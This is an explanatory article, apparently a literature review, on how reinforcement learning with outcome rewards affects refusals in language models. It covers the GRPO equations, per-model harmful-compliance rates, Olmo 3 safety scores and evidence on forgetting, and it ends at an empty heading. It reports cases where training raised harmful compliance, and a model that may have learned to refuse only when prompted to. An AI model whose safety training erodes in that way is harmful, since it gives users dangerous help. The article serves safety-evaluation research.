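# How outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning preserves or erodes refusals in language models

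## How outcome-rewarded training updates a model, and what counts as a refusal

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Many then train the same models further with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at a task and uses the scores to update its weights. In outcome-rewarded training, the score depends only on the end result, such as whether a maths answer is correct or code passes its tests. When a program checks the result, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The score doesn't measure refusals, and the evidence on how the training affects them is mixed. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found harmfulness essentially unchanged after RLVR on maths and code. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*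 (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to use a search tool became much less safe than their starting models when a search came before the refusal.

### Where refusals come from

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the later training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training shifts it toward whole responses that people prefer and away from those they like less, often using a reward model, a second network that predicts these preferences. The third and newest kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Models normally learn to refuse through SFT and preference training. The SFT examples can pair harmful requests with polite refusals,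 and the preference data can mark the refusal as the better response.

Not every model follows that order. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduced a widely copied reasoning model, R1, and an earlier version, R1-Zero, trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model without SFT. R1's training included a late stage that used a safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Because R1's refusals reflect both safety and outcome rewards, comparing the finished model with its base model cannot isolate the effect of the outcome reward.

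The refusals produced by this training can be highly stereotyped. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave 91 refusals to a set of harmful requests, and 87 of those refusals opened with the same few words of apology. The responses were greedy, meaning that the software picked the most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. In all seven models studied, a linear readout of the internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the response began, predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy response would be a refusal.

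That might suggest a switch, on for some prompts and off for others. In ordinary use, though, software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and the same prompt can get a refusal on one draw and an answer on the next. It is better to give each prompt $x$ a refusal probability:

$$p_{\text{refuse}}(x)=\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{refusals}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ produces response $y$. There are too many possible refusals to sum over, so researchers sample several responses and count the refusals.

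Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, sampling 20 responses to each prompt across five random seeds and four temperatures (the temperature sets how random the draw is). A judge model labelled each response as refusing, partial or complying. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of prompts changed label at least once. Part of this is measurement noise. At temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, 5 to 12 percent of prompts still changed label, which Larsen attributes to floating-point variation in the hardware and inconsistent judging. At temperature 1.0 the range was roughly 12 to 24 percent, so most of the instability there seems to come from sampling. The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, while requests about self-harm rarely changed label.

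Borderline prompts are those that the starting model refuses in some samples and answers in others. A small change in the weights can visibly change behaviour on these prompts, while a fairly large change can stay hidden on others. If training lowers a prompt's refusal probability from 0.95 to 0.70, greedy decoding may still produce a refusal both before and after training, although users would now get an answer 30% of the time. Cho and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and Yang and colleagues decoded greedily, so the two teams measured slightly different quantities.

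### One training step

In each step of R1-Zero's training, for example, the software samples 16 rollouts (complete responses) from the current model for each of 32 questions, 512 in total. A rule-based checker scores every rollout for answer correctness and format. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its comparison group. It then changes the weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. The developers ran 10,400 of these steps.

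The rule for changing the weights is the policy gradient ("policy" being the field's word for the model under training). The aim is to maximise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, over training prompts $x$ and responses $y$ sampled from the model. One cannot differentiate a program that checks an answer. One can differentiate the probability of producing that answer, and since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the whole expectation becomes

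$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

which a computer can estimate from samples. The estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise, and as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled response it leaves the expected gradient where it was, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the model's own responses is zero. Reward minus baseline is the advantage $A$. A response is a string of tokens, so its log-probability is a sum, and the formula takes its working form:

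$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[A(x,y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The expectation is taken only over the training prompts $\mathcal{D}$. A harmful request outside $\mathcal{D}$ contributes no term, but the update still changes the weights that produce the model's response to that request.

Algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which much work on reasoning models has since used, compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$,

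$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in rollout $i$ receives the same $A_i$.

On a maths problem with eight rollouts, a correct answer might earn 1 and a wrong one 0. If four are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update pushes up every token of the four correct rollouts, including any that didn't contribute to the right answer. If only one rollout is correct, it gets about +2.65 and the other seven about −0.38 each, so a correct rollout gets more weight when it is rare. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours such lopsided groups, and some variants of GRPO leave the division out.

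If all eight rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and denominator of the advantage are both zero. Implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantage is then zero for every rollout on that problem, and its rewards don't change the model. The same happens when all eight are wrong. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.

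The full GRPO objective adds two restraints. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$L_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

and the objective averages these contributions over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group and over the training prompts.

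The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model, because a token stops contributing gradient once its ratio moves outside the range $1\pm\varepsilon$ in the intended direction.

The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. It is zero when the two distributions match, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The developers set $\beta$ to 0.04 for *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero, where they also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. With the penalty on, the group of eight correct answers can still change the model, because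 the penalty can pull it back toward the reference if it has drifted. But the software estimates the divergence only on rollouts from training prompts, so it is unclear whether the penalty protects refusals on other prompts. Lambert reports that many reasoning recipes now drop the penalty, as *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* do.

GRPO is based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses the same clipped ratio but takes its baseline from a value model. This additional network predicts the eventual reward at each token, so tokens in one rollout can receive different advantages. PPO also usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO subtracts it in the objective.

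*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of SFT and reinforcement learning as a single expression, a weighted sum of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the tokens of some text. The methods differ only in the source of the text and the weights. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed dataset and every token has a weight of 1, even if the model previously gave it a low probability. In GRPO, the text comes from the current model (the training is on-policy) and the weight depends on the advantage, which can be negative. SFT has no negative weights, so it lowers the probability of a response only indirectly, by raising the probability of others.

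### Refusal, over-refusal and abstention

A model can decline for different reasons, and published "refusal rates" do not always refer to the same behaviour. Refusal in the strict sense means declining a request because the model treats it as harmful or not permitted. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and measure either how often it refuses or how often it gives the harmful help, which is called harmful compliance. Cho and colleagues used five sets with 1,418 prompts in all, covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and more general harms. When the prompts are attacks, written to draw out a harmful response, the rate of harmful compliance is usually called the attack success rate. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety score that is one minus this rate.

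The refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate need not add up to 100 percent, because a response that is off-topic, garbled or too vague to help anyone is neither a refusal nor harmful. Larsen found the lowest compliance at the highest temperature and suspected that the cause was incoherent output rather than greater caution. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) separates the two measures by having a judge model give one yes-or-no answer on whether the response is harmful and another on whether it refuses. The distinction also matters when comparing the conflicting results, because the studies measured different things. Cho and colleagues measured harmfulness with a predictor that gives scores from 0 to 4 and a yes-or-no classifier, neither of which counts refusals. Yang and colleagues had a judge model score the strength of the refusal from 1 to 5, and scored the safety of the answer and of each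 search query separately.

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. The common test is XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones on the surface. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports the refusal rate on these prompts and the harmful-response rates on three harmful sets (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak), then averages the four figures into one safety score. The separate figures are more informative than the average, because very different models can get the same average. A model that refused everything would score 0, 0, 0 and 100, for an average of 25, and so would a model that gave harmful help on a third of the prompts in each harmful set and never refused a harmless one.

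Abstention is declining to answer because the question has no answer or the model does not know it, rather than because answering could cause harm. Kini and colleagues tested abstention with questions about events from August to December 2025, after the training data of all their models ended, and counted explicit declines. They call the result a refusal rate, as they do for harmless ethics questions. Compared with their starting models, the GRPO-trained models declined more of the harmless ethics questions and fewer of the questions they had no way to answer. Pooling the two rates could therefore make it look as if little had changed.

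Nearly all of these measures depend on a judge model because tens of thousands of responses are too many to read by hand. Yang and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on 100 requests, and the refusal scores were within one point of each other 92 percent of the time. Larsen ran two judges over the same responses, and they agreed on 89.1 percent of labels. Judges often agree by chance when most responses are plain refusals, and the agreement corrected for chance was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Changing the judge also changed the share of unstable prompts for one model from 32 to 27.3 percent. A gap of a few points between two papers with different judges is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. A before-and-after comparison with the same judge and prompts, like the one by Cho and colleagues, is more reliable.

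*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), like much of the literature, reports harmful-response rates from a single generation per prompt. Over a large prompt set, this gives a fair estimate of the average rate because random variation between generations mostly cancels out. However, it cannot show which prompts the model became more or less likely to refuse. The expected average changes by the same amount whether ten prompts each drop from a 100% to a 90% chance of refusal or one prompt drops from 100% to 0%.

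## What happens to refusals when no training prompt is harmful

The simplest reason to expect refusals to survive is that the training data contain no harmful requests. Neither a set of maths problems nor a set of coding tasks with unit tests includes a request for bomb-making instructions. Training therefore never rewards or punishes the model for refusing one, and the policy gradient has no term that makes those refusals more or less likely.

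Training only on maths can still change a model's reply to a harmful request, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts rather than separate weights for each. The absence of harmful prompts rules out only one cause of change, which is direct reward or punishment for refusing. It also means that if maths training happens to weaken a refusal, there is no reward for refusing to restore it.

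Training on a maths set, which contains no harmful prompts, still avoids one threat to refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method that protects refusals, found that a very small amount of harmful training was enough to destabilise them.

But the argument doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it can't by itself explain why reinforcement learning in particular is safe. SFT on the same maths problems involves no harmful prompts either, so if the argument were sufficient, SFT on harmless data would preserve refusals equally well. Yet Cho and colleagues start from earlier findings that SFT weakens safety even on seemingly benign datasets, and their own SFT results are consistent with those findings.

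### The experiments of Cho and colleagues

The team compared six RLVR models with the models they started from, all from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family and with either 7 or 32 billion parameters (7B or 32B). Three were public releases: two maths models from the SimpleRL-Zoo project and a coding model called CodeR1. The team trained the other three on maths. It reports the training set as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in the main text, but as the harder MATH dataset in the table of training settings. Neither is a source of harmful requests. For comparison, the team added two public SFT models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, which other developers had built by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on worked solutions to reasoning problems.

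Every model answered the same 1,418 harmful prompts, with no system message and "Let's think step by step" added after each request. For each prompt, the team subtracted the starting model's result from the trained model's, so a positive difference means the trained model's response was more harmful. This pairing removes variation caused by some prompts being more provocative than others.

Averaged over the six RLVR models, the 0-to-4 harmfulness score changed by −0.019 (95 percent confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006), and the harmful rate, measured by the yes-or-no classifier, changed by −0.032 (−0.041 to −0.023). For the two SFT models, the score rose by 0.828 and the harmful rate by 0.2475, or roughly one more harmful response for every four prompts.

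The team ran three ablations, each varying one feature of the training. The first compared GRPO with REINFORCE++, which computes its baseline differently, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The second compared 7B with 32B models trained on maths, and the third compared a model trained on code with one trained on maths. The team judged the differences in harmfulness score to be slight or negligible in all three. When it evaluated its 32B model, raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 did not increase the harmfulness score, but removing the phrase "step by step" from the prompt changed it. Evaluations before and after training therefore need the same prompt format.

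Cho and colleagues prove a bound on the change in safety, which depends on the KL penalty. They also conclude that the safety-capability trade-off depends on whether the reward is verifiable, but their detailed results make this conclusion look too strong.

### The six models behind the average

The paper reports each model's results on each of the five prompt sets. Averaging these results, weighted by set size, gives one figure per model, and the means of the six changes match the published averages to within rounding.

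| Starting model | Training | Harmful rate before | Harmful rate after | Change in rate | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | GRPO, maths | 0.260 | 0.286 | +0.026 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | GRPO, maths | 0.598 | 0.510 | −0.088 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | REINFORCE++, maths | 0.598 | 0.394 | −0.204 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 0.145 | 0.152 | +0.006 | −0.21 |
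| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, maths | 0.145 | 0.169 | +0.023 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, maths | 0.098 | 0.138 | +0.040 | +0.19 |

The harmful rate rose in four of the six models. It fell only in the two that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths. On I-BeaverTails, the largest prompt set, the starting model's rate of 0.626 dropped to 0.526 with GRPO and 0.38 with REINFORCE++. The average change in the harmful rate across all six models is −0.032, but without these two it is about +0.024.

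There is a good case for leaving out base models, which have had no instruction tuning (SFT and preference training), if the question is whether refusals survive, because they rarely refuse in the first place. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, measured near-zero refusal in base checkpoints and reliable refusal in their instruction-tuned counterparts.

A lower harmful rate in a base model does not necessarily mean that it learned to refuse, either. The classifier is instructed not to count vague or very short responses as harmful, so a model can lower its rate by giving worse answers. This may have happened with the REINFORCE++ model. Its harmful rate fell by about a third while its harmfulness score hardly changed, and it solved 57.8 percent of MATH500, a test of competition math problems, compared with 63.6 percent for its starting model. These results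 would fit a general loss of quality, but nobody counted the model's refusals, so this explanation remains a guess.

The results for the three instruction-tuned models, which are the relevant ones, are mildly unfavourable. The clearest case is the 32B model on I-BeaverTails, where the harmful rate rose from 0.099 to 0.157 on 1,000 prompts. Combining the two published standard errors as if the samples were independent gives about 0.015, so the rise is nearly four standard errors. On each of the other four sets, the count of harmful responses changed by two or fewer. The 7B maths model's harmful rate on I-BeaverTails also rose, from 0.143 to 0.171, but that is less than two standard errors and could be chance.

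The two judges gave opposite results for the coding model. Its harmful rate barely rose, while its harmfulness score fell by 0.21, the largest change in either direction among the six. The average score change for the three instruction-tuned models was only about +0.02 because one sizeable fall offset two rises. The conclusion from the model-size ablation is also questionable. The team saw only a slight difference between its 7B and 32B models, but the 32B model's increase was about twice as large on the score and nearly twice as large on the rate.

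An increase of four percentage points is small compared with the effect of SFT, but it raises the 32B model's starting rate by about 40 percent. Most people would not call a rise of that size "essentially unchanged".

### What the statistical test can support

The team tested the null hypothesis that training left harmfulness unchanged against the alternative that it increased. The p-values were 0.971 for the score and 1.000 for the rate, so the pooled data give no evidence of an average increase. They don't establish that there was no change, and a one-sided test of this kind cannot detect a decrease. The confidence interval for the change in the rate lies wholly below zero, so on the paper's figures RLVR reduced harm on average, again because of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

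The usual way to support a claim of preservation is to choose the largest tolerable increase, say two percentage points, and check whether the whole interval lies below it. The pooled interval would pass this test. But it is narrow because it is based on thousands of prompt-level comparisons, while the claim is about a training method, and there are only six independent training runs, with changes ranging from −0.204 to +0.040. If the six runs are the sample, the standard error of the average change in rate is about 0.039, which is larger than the average itself, so it is hard to predict even the direction of the change in a seventh run.

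### Why the comparison with SFT is unequal

Both SFT models, OpenThinker and s1.1, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the fair comparison is with the one RLVR model that also started there. Its harmful rate rose by 0.040, compared with 0.152 for OpenThinker and 0.343 for s1.1. The RLVR model's rate still rose least, which is the best evidence in the paper that something about RLVR erodes refusals less than SFT does.

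The cause remains unclear, because the three models differ in more than the training method. They were trained on different problems, and the SFT models imitated text that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had not written. The gap between the two SFT models is larger than the gap between OpenThinker and the RLVR model, so the choice of data evidently matters a great deal.

The models also improved by very different amounts. On AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the starting model scored 13.3 percent. RLVR raised this to 16.7 percent, a gain of one problem, while OpenThinker reached 60.0 percent and s1.1 reached 53.3 percent. The team's 7B instruction-tuned model also gained little from its maths training. Its accuracy fell from 91.4 to 90.4 percent on GSM8K and from 77.2 to 76.2 percent on MATH500, although it solved a few more AIME24 problems.

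Training problems that were too easy would produce small gains like these. A model that already solves nine problems in ten will often get every rollout in a group right, and the reward then changes neither its maths nor its refusals. So the instruction-tuned models may have kept most of their refusals partly because training changed them little. To separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of learning, one would train the same starting model on the same problems with SFT and with RLVR, then compare refusals at equal gains in accuracy.

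### Safety scores before and after reinforcement learning in Olmo 3

Some developers publish safety scores for each stage of training, which allows another test with starting models that do refuse. The Allen Institute for AI did so in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models. The family's Instruct branch answers directly, while its Think branch writes out its reasoning first. Both went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model), then reinforcement learning. Higher scores mean safer models.

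| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised the safety score in three models and lowered it by 2.3 points in Instruct 7B. In Instruct 32B, DPO reduced safety more than reinforcement learning did. These results don't look like an erosion of refusals, and a KL penalty cannot be the reason, because the developers did not use one.

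The 68.8 in the table is Think 32B's safety score after 750 steps. The developers continued the run to 2,300 steps on the same prompts, and the score rose to 83.6. This counts against the no-signal argument, which gives no reason to expect a shift of nearly 15 points in either direction. Either the change came through the shared weights, or the rewards did bear on refusals after all.

The second possibility can't be ruled out, because the runs included general chat as well as maths and code. Chat made up about 21,000 of the roughly 105,000 prompts for the Think models and about 50,000 of the 172,000 for the Instruct models. Another language model graded the quality of each chat response from 0 to 1. The developers drew many of the chat prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and from the training mix of an earlier model, Tülu 3, which also included safety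 prompts. They list no safety category for the reinforcement learning stage, but some harmful requests may have slipped in from these sources. If the grading model gave polite refusals high scores, training would then have directly rewarded refusing.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) independently tested the 7B checkpoints in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They took one greedy response to each of 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the final answers as safe or unsafe. In the Instruct branch, the unsafe rate changed little after reinforcement learning. It fell from 5.3 to 3.9 percent on SORRY-Bench (about six fewer unsafe answers) and rose from 8.9 to 9.8 percent on AILuminate (about eleven more). In the Think branch, it fell from 12.2 to 7.6 percent on SORRY-Bench and from 18.2 to 15.3 percent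 on AILuminate.

The measured rate of unsafe answers depended heavily on the judge. SORRY-Bench's own judge found that the final Instruct model fulfilled 24.1 percent of the harmful requests, while Claude Haiku marked 3.9 percent of the answers unsafe. But the two judges agreed on the direction of change. With SORRY-Bench's judge, the rate fell slightly for Instruct, from 24.9 to 24.1 percent, and more for Think, from 46.3 to 34.6 percent. Two independent evaluations therefore support the developers' result for the Think branch, but the small loss the developers measured in Instruct 7B appears on only one of the two prompt sets.

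### The same base model, five sets of prompts

Latif and colleagues also measured the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. These models come closer to the conditions of the no-signal argument because one version was trained on maths alone and another on code alone.

| Olmo 3 7B model | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe on AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
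| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2 | 25.8 |

The maths model did slightly better than the base model on one set and slightly worse on the other, roughly as expected from the argument. By contrast, the unsafe rates of the chat and instruction-following models on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3 to 55.7 percent after training from the same starting weights. The content of the training prompts and the behaviour being rewarded evidently matter a lot, even when no stage of training has taught the model to refuse.

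As with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a lower unsafe rate in these comparisons with the base model may reflect less useful answers rather than more refusals. The base model also received raw text prompts while the RL-Zero models received chat-formatted ones, so comparing the five trained models with each other is more reliable than comparing any of them with the base.

### How much a null result can show

Suppose a team trains an instruction-tuned model on maths and finds its refusals intact. To attribute this to the absence of harmful prompts, the team would need a comparison run that included harmful prompts and changed the model's refusals. Latif and colleagues did something close to that comparison run while trying to make a model safer.

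They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO on 800 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. They rewarded the model directly for refusing the harmful requests and for helping with the harmless ones. The run lasted 300 steps with a KL penalty of 0.04, and they tested the checkpoint from step 150, where validation reward had peaked. On 200 new harmful prompts, with eight responses to each, the unsafe rate went from 15.4 to 15.2 percent. The 95 percent interval for the change ran from −1.9 to +1.6 percentage points.

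GRPO barely changed the unsafe rate when four-fifths of the training prompts were harmful and the model was rewarded for refusing them. One reason may be that a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests during training, and the test left that prompt out. The model could have learned to refuse only when told to. The result also comes from a single run on a single model. Even so, it means that a maths run of similar length that leaves refusals unchanged is weak evidence that the lack of harmful prompts protected them.

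## Learning from the model's own samples

Even with the same maths problems, SFT and RLVR can train on very different text, because RLVR uses only the model's own rollouts. A solution that the model would write once in a million attempts almost never appears in those rollouts, so the reward can't reinforce it directly. Training on its own rollouts tends to keep the model close to its starting point, which might explain why RLVR erodes refusals less than SFT does, whatever the training prompts contain.

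### The nearest policy that always succeeds

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 20 percent of its samples and by method B in 1 percent, and fails in the other 79 percent. Many policies would solve the problem every time, including one that uses only A, one that uses only B, and any mixture of the two. The KL divergence measures how far each policy is from the starting model, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

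To find the nearest one, discard the failures and keep everything else in proportion. The resulting policy $q$ uses A in 20 of every 21 samples and B in the remaining one. Each successful response is now $1/0.21$ times as probable as under the starting model $\pi_0$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=-\ln(0.21)\approx 1.6\text{ nats}$$

A policy that uses only B makes B a hundred times as probable as it was initially, which puts it $-\ln(0.01)$, or about 4.6 nats, from the starting policy. SFT on solutions that all use B pulls the model toward that distant policy, although A would have scored just as well. In 64 rollouts of the problem, we would expect about 13 to use A and fewer than one to use B, so reinforcement learning mostly reinforces A.

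Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that when the reward is 0 or 1, discarding the failed samples always gives the distribution that diverges least from the starting one among all those with only successful samples. They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the nearest always-successful policy that the model can represent, even without a KL penalty. One condition is that the representable policies form an exponential family. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally satisfy this condition, so this second result gives a reason to expect that training will tend toward nearby policies but does not guarantee it.

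### KL drift as a predictor of forgetting

To measure forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty on the same prompts. The worked solutions for SFT came from DeepSeek-R1 in maths and GPT-4o in chemistry. They trained dozens of models with different settings and looked for the best scores on older benchmarks at each level of accuracy on the new task. This let them compare the two methods at equal gains, which Cho and colleagues did not do, but they measured skills rather than refusals.

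As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on older tasks stayed nearly constant with GRPO but fell with SFT. They fell most steeply when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with large losses. SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The team then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. This needed hundreds of training runs, which would have taken too much compute with language models, so they used a small network instead. They first trained it to name items of clothing in pictures and to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity (any even digit for a 4, for instance). They then trained it further on the parity task alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot. Because each digit has several correct labels, networks with the same accuracy can have quite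 different output distributions.

On the parity task, forgetting plotted against KL drift followed a single curve for both SFT and reinforcement learning. A quadratic fit explained 96 percent of the variance on that task and 71 percent in the language-model experiments.

To test whether the distance matters or only correlates with forgetting, the team also varied it directly. For each digit image, they calculated the always-correct labelling nearest to the starting network's outputs, then used those labels for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched the reinforcement learning trade-off. In these experiments, then, forgetting depended on the distribution being learned, and reinforcement learning did well because it tended to find one close to the starting network's.

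The theorem minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, but the best predictor of forgetting was the reverse, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, with the starting model first. In the example above, this reverse divergence is infinite for any policy that never fails, because the starting model puts 79 percent of its probability on responses that such a policy never gives. If the new policy succeeds 99 percent of the time instead, the divergence is about 3.1 nats when A and B keep their original ratio and about 4.5 when nearly everything goes to B. Keeping the ratio therefore gives the smaller drift in both directions. In the toy task, the theorem's version also predicted forgetting almost as well (93 percent of the variance), so the mismatch probably matters little.

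### Own samples or negative examples

GRPO might forget less than SFT because it uses on-policy samples or because it gives wrong answers negative weights. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two explanations by testing two other methods on the chemistry task.

| Method | Source of the text | Lowers the probability of wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current model | No |
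| SimPO | Other models | Yes |
| SFT | Other models | No |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct rollouts a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the current model's own correct answers. SimPO, a preference-training method, in this experiment compared correct answers with incorrect ones sampled from an external model. 1–0 Reinforce reached the same accuracy as GRPO with similarly little drift and forgetting, while SimPO behaved like SFT. The team therefore attributes the low drift and forgetting to on-policy data rather than negative examples.

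However, the offline methods used text that was both older than the current model and written by a different model, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the damage.

### Why the samples need to be fresh

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, separate the effect of training on a model's own responses from the effect of sampling those responses afresh as training proceeds. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). Ordinary SFT used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In a variant they call Self-SFT, they sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs.

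Self-SFT forgot a great deal, even though the result in *RL's Razor* implies that those filtered samples come from the nearest always-successful policy and so should cause very little forgetting. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on held-out tasks, in percentage points, with the KL drift on the training task in brackets.

| Model | Training task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
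| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

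GRPO had the smallest drift and the smallest loss in every row, as expected if drift determines forgetting. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model that drifted further forgot less in four of the six rows. Drift is also a poor guide to forgetting across tasks. The Llama model drifted by 70.6 nats in GRPO training on Countdown and lost nothing, while the Qwen model drifted by only 3.0 in Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. Chen and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.52 between drift and forgetting, and conclude that the relationship is less simple than Shenfeld and colleagues suggest.

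Collecting new samples at the start of each epoch largely solved the problem. On the two Qwen models, this matched the target accuracy of ordinary SFT with mild or no forgetting. Chen's team also found that removing GRPO's KL penalty usually didn't increase forgetting, and that REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, usually caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. They conclude that the on-policy data was the main reason for the low forgetting.

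A likely reason is that the $\nabla\log\pi$ term in the policy gradient averages to zero over a model's own current samples. Once nearly every sample is correct, training on fresh correct samples therefore no longer pushes the model in any particular direction. Training on a fixed set of old samples keeps pushing the model toward those exact texts long after it has learned to solve the problems. This can't be the full explanation, because SFT on text saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself, even though that text was also fixed.

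Training on fresh text from the model is not always enough to prevent forgetting. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes the responses, and the same model, given additional information, acts as a teacher by setting target probabilities for their tokens. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an average held-out score of 42.4 after such training on code, compared with 41.8 for GRPO and 41.4 for SFT on the teacher's successful answers. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) instead found more forgetting with self-distillation than with GRPO. Its analysis suggests that the teacher is the cause, because it can change how often the model gives each successful response relative to the others, as well as the overall success rate. In the earlier example, a teacher that favoured method B would move the model further from its starting point for the same success rate.

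### Forward and reverse KL

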